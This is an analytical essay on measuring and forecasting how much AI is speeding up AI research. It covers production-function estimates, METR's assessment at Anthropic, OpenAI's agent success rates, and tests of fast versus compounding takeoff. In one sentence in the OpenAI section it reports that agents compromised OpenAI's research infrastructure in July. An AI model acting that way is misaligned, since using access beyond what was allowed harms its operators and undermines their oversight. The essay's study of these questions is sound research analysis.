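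Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

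The conflict therefore depends on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models, and the data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though this number is one of the two inputs whose ratio they were trying to explain.

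Later work has mostly restated the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

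The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck but thought AI could get much more out of it. Their guesses imply that AI could make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster. If those figures were ceilings on discovery in the function above, the elasticities would be about 0.5 and 0.8.

Such a ceiling applies only at a given moment. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* (2026) points out that the function describes how today's inputs produce today's research, and that better algorithms can later make the same chips more productive. But AI labour uses chips too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took a fifth of the chips that would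 otherwise run experiments, the tenfold uplift in the Cobb-Douglas case would make discovery 2.8 times as fast, instead of 3.2 times.

### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Researchers can also follow the same chain backward, from an observed change in overall progress to the labour uplift needed to cause it. Cotra (2026) did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. She works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

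Effective compute grows at the combined rate of compute multipliers and training compute. Let s be the share of growth that came from multipliers at the old pace, and let m be how many times faster they must now arrive. If training compute grows as before, a doubling requires

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If multipliers supplied half of the growth, m is 3, and if they supplied two thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift must be m squared, or 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. She describes this as each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

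Her range for m looks reasonable but may be slightly low. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, multipliers would supply about 42–60% of growth, and m would be between 2.7 and 3.4. Squaring m gives an uplift of 7 to 11, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

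The production function matters much more. The table gives the labour uplift needed for different values of m, assuming experiment compute follows its previous path.

| Production function | m = 2 | m = 2.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 39x |
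| Elasticity 0.7, equal weights | 5.4x | 12x | 26x |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Much of the public disagreement about uplift is about which row to use. Redwood Research uses an exponent of 0.55 and m of 2.5, and calculates that overall progress would double at an uplift of about 5.3. It puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about 8. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. That would be an uplift of about 40 if its staff's fourfold figure is the right comparison, which implies a labour exponent of only 0.25 with m at 2.5. Kwa gives a lower threshold of 3.5, but he asks when AI would double the speed of research, not of overall progress, so m is 2.

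The last row also tests the assumption of an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights. If AI labour doubled Anthropic's pace while experiment compute stayed on trend, compute must be a less severe bottleneck than that assumption implies. Faster growth in compute would weaken this conclusion. In Cotra's version, twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicted would halve the labour uplift needed.

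Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find depends on β in the growth equation. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and has now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times as high as on the old path. If β is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, each unit of research now yields 28% less growth than it would have on that path. Labour uplift must rise from 6.3 to about 12 to hold the new pace. It must reach about 9 if β is 0.2, and about 23 if β is 0.8. Cotra's figure of 10 is towards the low end of this range.

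AI's contribution can therefore grow rapidly while the pace of progress stays constant. With β at 0.4, uplift would have to keep nearly doubling every six months for progress to stay twice as fast as before. AI's contribution would almost quadruple in a year, but a forecaster who saw a level pace over that year might conclude that it had levelled off.

Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12-fold. This agreement adds only a little support for her estimate, because people can judge their own speed very badly. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI probably explains part of that mistake, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. But they had also reported a fourfold gain in the spring, when outside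 estimates were much lower.

### Gains that depend on scale

These calculations treat all compute multipliers alike, but a multiplier found on a small model may be much larger or smaller on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

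Most of the missing gain seems to come from two innovations whose value grows with compute. One is replacing the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer. The other is Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text.

| Source of gain | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x |
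| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6x |
| All together | About 3,360x |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings. Gundlach and colleagues got this share by extrapolating a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to how well anyone could have tuned an LSTM. But when they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

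If this pattern continues, speedrun records and similar narrow improvements at one small size belong mostly to the group that supplied about an eighth of past progress. Some of the apparently steady flow of discoveries also came from companies applying a few old ideas with more compute. A higher labour uplift would not have sped up that part, so the share of progress that responds to labour would be smaller than two thirds, and Cotra's calculation would require an even larger uplift.

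Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing without more training compute. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that no company had enough chips to use. They also see reason to doubt this case, since researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods.

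Multiplying gains that were measured separately causes another error. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains they had measured, they got a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies gains from unrelated papers makes the same error. The speedrun avoids it because contestants test each change on top of the previous record.

The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. In these estimates, *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers. As companies train larger mixture-of-experts models, that advantage stays the same, but their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. A forecaster should therefore measure gains against a recent method.

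Better training data may matter more than either model design or optimizers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public methods and public text datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were too small to capture gains that appear only at scale, and careful data selection may matter less for large models. Kernel benchmarks don't test work on data at all, and almost all the speedrun records came from changes to the model, its training procedure or its code. Automated research might still speed up work on data, since agents can repeatedly run experiments that compare one dataset with another.

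Agents could also speed up only some parts of training. The remaining parts would then limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and progress would slow again. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

Small experiments are also most likely to mislead when they test new architectures. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. A future design might do worse than its rivals on a small model but better on a large one, and an agent that keeps only what improves a five-minute training run would discard it. To recognise such a design, the agent would have to test ideas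 at several sizes, which takes compute that extra labour cannot provide.

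## Comparing narrow results with direct measurements of acceleration

Forecasters can avoid many of these assumptions by measuring how fast a company's models are improving and then estimating how much of any change AI caused. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Only months earlier, agents working alone in METR's speedrun experiment had made little further progress on a problem that was already well optimised.

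### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

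The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Analysis | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |
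| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. The choice of analysis adds more uncertainty, and the lowest estimates across analyses show hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make its recent growth look too steep and put 1.4 closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 would be the better figure.

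A single jump can also raise a year's average pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph. The recent trend in the redrawn graph is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. The scores also fit fairly well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the earlier slope was 15, growth next year would then be about 25 points instead of 29. If the slope didn't change after the jump, growth would return to 15 points a year.

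The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers that last possibility in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He thinks that the public models' scores could support it but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out. Larger models also usually need more training compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

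METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. If the 80% refers to growth above the old rate, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace as follows.

| Total pace relative to the old rate | Pace with AI's contribution only, if AI caused 80% | If AI caused 50% |
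|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 1.95x |

The claim that progress has doubled is stronger if it means that AI caused all of the doubling. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to account for a doubling.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's overall judgement is close to the public AECI figure, so the redacted evidence probably did not contradict that figure. Outsiders cannot tell how much independent support it added.

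METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. None of this strongly suggests that the estimate is too high or too low. But Anthropic controlled the data METR saw and what METR could publish, so the assessment is less independent than an audit with guaranteed access.

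### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

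*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic's latest risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

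In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the measurement error, so "not yet by a factor of 2" suggested more precision than the data allowed.

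In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. Anthropic based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A forecaster should treat the claim as a prediction by well-informed insiders. It should not be added to METR's measurement as a second one, because METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same internal data.

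### Acceleration without a feedback loop

A curve can also steepen for reasons unrelated to AI improving AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

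Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold.

| Year | First company | Second company | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 4.2x |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 5.1x |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 6.6x |

The growth rate of total revenue rises every year, although neither company's own growth rate does. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total. If it did, the industry's growth would really accelerate, but this would not show that AI was speeding up research, because revenue also depends on prices, sales and the supply of chips.

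New training methods can also steepen a curve. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

This affects METR's comparison because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that release and by 20 afterwards, the baseline would average about 14 points a year. The current pace, at 1.9 times the baseline, would be about 27, which is only about 1.35 times the pace in the reasoning period. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among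 the reasons the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate.

### OpenAI's figures on agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents used by the company's researchers ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the total human working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI measured running time, which includes time agents spend failing at tasks without contributing anything to research.

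Spending on agents has grown even faster. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports use of up to $23,000 a day. These figures show how useful researchers expect agents to be, but they don't measure how much research the agents produce.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

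The value of such gains depends on how much human time each attempt takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the person has to start again if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07x |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4x |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7x |
| 95% | 0.65 hours | 4.6x |

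Under these assumptions, agents saved very little time in March but almost a third of it in October. Usefulness can therefore grow much faster than a success rate. Uneven ability also limits the overall speed-up. Under the same assumptions, someone who split their time equally between monitoring and inference code would work only about 1.5 times as fast overall, despite the 2.7-fold speed-up in monitoring.

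The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% covers delegated tasks. Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI reported in September that their choices were changing, with notable growth in monitoring and technical help. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all others, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 46% as monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of tasks. Comparing only tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem. Researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

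In August, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents can't account for all of the increase. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

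Safety decisions can also affect the pace of progress. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers, on its latest models for two weeks. A forecaster who saw progress slow that summer could have wrongly attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns.

### Trials and self-reports

Randomised trials are the usual way to separate AI's effect from other changes. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, but current agents are so much better that this result is now mainly of historical interest. The developers also wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, which is still relevant because surveys depend on the same kind of judgement.

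METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but could not rely on the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give three reasons. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who volunteered. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

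Refusals matter most because the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Suppose AI makes half of all developers twice as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast, for an average of 1.55. If four fifths of the first group refuse to join the trial, the average among those who remain is 1.25, and the trial would miss more than half of the gain. METR (2026) nevertheless took its new data as a sign that more recent models speed developers up.

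Surveys do not require anyone to give up AI, but their answers are hard to interpret. wunan, another LessWrong user, quotes a post about an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. A mean so far above the median implies a few people gave very high figures. wunan doubts the numbers because developers in METR's trial overestimated their gains.

Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence.

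Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring and a 12-fold uplift in autumn. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and better algorithms supply two thirds of progress, these uplifts imply overall progress at 1.7 and 2.6 times the old rate, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Progress should then have sped up considerably within the year. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both values, so the AECI data can neither confirm nor rule out such a change.

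### Why the July and November results differ

METR's July experiment measured what an agent could add to one problem without help, whereas the November assessment measured how fast a company improved while its staff directed many agents. The best agent's expenditure horizon of only $3,300 in the July experiment is therefore easier to reconcile with a doubling of progress at a whole company than it first appears.

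The two results agree on full autonomy. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

The gap also depends on which estimate of the acceleration is right. If progress is at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, the assumptions used for the staff's reports imply a labour uplift of about 4.3. If the figure for all developers is more accurate, the required uplift is only about 2.2, which is lower than Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code output and much easier to reconcile with the July result.

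An agent that runs out of ideas on one problem can still help a researcher with the next. Opus 4.8 contributed about 22 hours' worth of human work to the speedrun before people became the better value. If an agent did the same for a researcher on one new problem each week, without taking any of her own time, her 40-hour week would yield 62 hours of work, an uplift of 1.55. An uplift of 4.3 would require six such problems a week. At $3,300 each, that is about $4,000 per working day, which is more than OpenAI's median researcher spent on AI in October but far less than the heaviest users spent.

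This calculation is optimistic because she would have to find the problems and check the results, and because six separate contributions are worth less than one person working six times as fast. But it shows that the limit METR found in July is compatible with a large effect across a company. The 1.8-fold speedup in METR's small pilot of people working with Fable 5 also suggests that the effect could be large.

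The July experiment left out Fable 5, which seems able to get further on its own than Opus 4.8. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also found that public models are improving quickly and that their improvement is getting harder to measure.

The acceleration METR measured began in October 2025, when Anthropic's staff had weaker models than the best ones in the July experiment. Newer models may explain why AI now drives most of the acceleration, but not why it started. This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a new model's arrival and its effect on later models.

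Including unreleased models changes the measurements only modestly. Mowshowitz reports that including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In METR's graph, two internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same underlying models, so other internal models could be much further ahead.

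**Larger budgets.** Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. METR gave each agent up to $10,000, which a researcher spending $2,400 a day would use in just over four days. Over a working year, that researcher would spend $600,000. But most of the agents in July had nearly stopped improving before their money ran out, so a larger budget for the same problem would probably have made little difference. Extra money is more useful for trying many problems, or for testing whether an idea still works on a larger model.

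The speedrun is not representative of a company's research. People and agents had already searched heavily for ways to improve it, whereas a company constantly creates fresh problems as it changes its data, training methods and infrastructure. Much of the company's work is also unlike a speedrun. At OpenAI, for example, agents help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding help sessions as attendance fell. This help can save a researcher hours without producing a discovery, so a record-setting contest would not capture most of the benefit. But the speedrun's automatic score makes it easier for agents than research problems where people disagree about what counts as success.

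**Benchmark-focused training** would make the November figure too high, because Anthropic's models could be improving faster on benchmarks than on the work that matters for research. AECI mostly covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR is unsure how well the result extends to messier work. The best models are also increasingly close to the maximum score on the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

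OpenAI's success rates are a partial check, because they come from tasks researchers wanted done. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is hard to attribute to benchmark training, though changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of it. The rise was also at a different company, so it makes a real improvement at Anthropic more plausible but doesn't confirm its size.

Of the five explanations, human direction and the wider range of tasks probably matter most, because they apply to the whole period and don't require agents working alone to be much better than METR found in July. Newer models probably became more important during 2026. Benchmark-focused training could explain much of the remaining gap, especially if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

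## Which observations would separate slow from fast takeoff

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but this doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Takeoff could still last many years if this was a one-time increase, or be over within months if the pace keeps doubling. Agents would probably keep setting records in both cases.

The table compares the predictions of the steady, compounding and threshold hypotheses. In the last column, the "missing ability" is whatever AI must gain before progress jumps.

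| Observation | Steady | Compounding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another speedrun record | Expected, because more attempts bring more records | Expected, because attempts also get better | Expected, because records don't require the missing ability |
| Another faster kernel | Expected until kernels approach the hardware limit | Expected, up to the same limit | Expected, up to the same limit |
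| More AI-written code | Expected, because coding is easy to automate | Expected, for the same reason | Expected, because coding is not the missing ability |
| Growth in AI ability, with compute growth unchanged | Level, because AI's help only offsets harder problems | Rises every year, because better AI does more research | Level, then jumps when the ability arrives |
| Time for software efficiency to double | Roughly constant | Shorter each time | Roughly constant, then suddenly much shorter |
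| Agents' returns at large budgets | Flatten somewhat later with each model, but problems get harder too | Flatten much later with each model | Flatten early, until one generation hardly flattens at all |
| Ideas that AI finds | Mostly adaptations, with a few deep ideas | Gradually deeper, and more of them work at scale | Mostly adaptations, then original ideas within a short time |
| A shortage of experiment compute | Slows progress a lot, because experiments remain the bottleneck | Slows progress less each year, because experiments need less compute | Slows progress a lot until AI can choose experiments much better |
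| Time between automation milestones | Many years, because the pace does not rise | Shrinks from years to months | A long wait, then several milestones close together |

### Records, kernels and AI-written code

Suppose a forecaster gives agents a 98% chance of setting another speedrun record in 2027 if progress is compounding, and a 95% chance if it is steady. If she starts with a 25% probability that progress is compounding, a record would raise it to less than 26%, while a year without one would lower it to about 12%. Only a year without a record would change her estimate much.

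Other benchmark results have the same weakness. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in CORE-Bench in 2024, and 15 months later they had saturated the benchmark. This is consistent with all three hypotheses, since reproducing research is much easier than choosing what to research. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

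Growth in AI-written code is evidence against only one extreme view, that other research work is a strict bottleneck. A reader of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code output reasoned that, under this view, if coding once took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either other work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code does little for research.

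### Whether the pace keeps rising

The most direct test is to measure the pace again. In dprkay's version of METR's graph, Anthropic's internal benchmark index, AECI, has recently grown by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. The next table shows what AECI's growth would be in 2027 under three simple assumptions.

| Pace in 2027 | First half | Second half | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to 15 points a year | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
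| Stays at 29 points a year | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Doubles smoothly during the year | 17.3 | 24.5 | 42 |

By the end of June, a doubling pace would put the index less than three points higher than a level pace would, and a single unusually good model could also produce that gap. By December the gap would be 13 points, so data from early 2027 probably won't settle the question, but a full year of data might. A level pace would fit both the steady hypothesis and a threshold that AI has not yet reached.

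A forecaster would also need to know how fast training and experiment compute grew, because a company can speed up its progress by buying chips. Only the companies and outsiders with access like METR's can see this, though Epoch AI can estimate it less precisely from public information.

The benchmarks must also be hard enough to measure further improvement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the test had so few long tasks left that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so this interval of 3.6 doublings covered roughly two years of progress.

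*Software efficiency* is a second measure. A tester fixes a level of ability and records how long the compute needed to reach it takes to halve. Outside researchers can do this with public methods, and companies can use their own, which are probably better. Shorter and shorter halving times would be evidence of compounding, but the change could be slow. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes nine months, the doubling time takes almost three years to halve.

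### Larger budgets, deeper ideas and scarce compute

METR could repeat its expenditure-horizon experiment with each new generation of models, using fresh problems and budgets well above $10,000. The most informative figure would be the gain at which agents level off. A gradual rise in that figure across generations would fit the compounding hypothesis and, to some extent, the steady one. A jump within one generation from levelling off at 2% to keeping up with people at every budget would be much more likely under the threshold hypothesis.

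Outsiders can also grade the depth of AI-found ideas, as METR did for the speedrun, and test the ideas at several model sizes. Only companies can test them at frontier scale, but outsiders can see which methods other developers adopt. If an agent invented an optimizer and several developers then used it in large training runs, as they did with Muon, that would be a far better sign of compounding than dozens of small records.

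A result can be useful without being deep, though. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many already knew its main ingredient. If so, an agent that keeps combining known ideas might find the next such advance. A forecaster should therefore give an adaptation of known ideas full credit if it brings a large saving at scale.

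A company could measure how much its research depends on compute by halving the experiment compute of some randomly chosen teams. If no amount of labour could make up for missing experiments, those teams' progress would fall by half. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute exponent of 0.45, it would fall by 27%. If the loss shrank from year to year, that would suggest researchers were learning to get more from each experiment, which would be evidence for compounding. Delayed chip deliveries could serve as a rougher test.

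### Automation milestones

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses farming and chess to illustrate the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy, which measure how much a field depends on people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, where machines alone could keep the work going. Without modern machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner is only a hindrance.

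Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units of research a year.

| Stage | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 21 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

At parity, losing AI would reduce research slightly more than losing the people, but in this example losing the people would still cut research by 79%. Cotra has also used a stricter standard for "full automation", which is reached somewhat after parity. Under that standard, a leading company that fired all its technical staff would lose less than 25% of its pace.

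She applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. A long gap between the two sets would mean AI research could advance quickly while its hardware supply still depended on people.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that research at a company left entirely to AI agents would probably stop within weeks. A company could test this by leaving a few projects to agents for a month and comparing their progress with that of similar projects that people direct. The share of normal progress the agents maintained would show movement towards parity long before they reached it.

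In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) proposes a more visible event, in which a model trains its successor from start to finish. In May he did not expect this in 2026 but thought it could happen within a year or two. He also thought it would be easier to demonstrate with a model behind the frontier. A delay of a few months between that demonstration and one at the frontier would favour fast takeoff, while a delay of several years would suggest that scale or judgement remained a bottleneck.

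### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra argues that better AI should speed researchers up more, and that they should then improve AI faster still. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The growth equation shows how a figure of about a year can arise. If its exponents stay fixed and growth is accelerating, the pace doubles each time software improves by a certain factor. At twice the pace, the same improvement takes half the time. If the last doubling of the pace took 12 months, the next would take six, then three, and so on, so all the remaining doublings together would take 12 months. Real progress would hit some limit before the series ended, but it could pass superintelligence first.

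Forecasters can check for this pattern by plotting 1 divided by the pace. Under fixed exponents, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's report that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level by November 2026. One version of its forecast assumes 1.2 times for May. The reciprocals are 0.83 for May and 0.59 for November, and a line through them reaches zero about 14 months after November. If the May figure had been 1.4, the line would reach zero 28 months after November.

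A difference of 0.2 in one uncertain estimate thus doubles the remaining time. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically. Two data points also cannot show whether the plot is straight, so a third and fourth from 2027 would be more useful than a more elaborate model of the first two.

### Where the extrapolation could fail

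Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages. Better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Compounding requires the whole loop to stay strong. METR's report strongly persuaded him that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderately that an intelligence explosion will follow.

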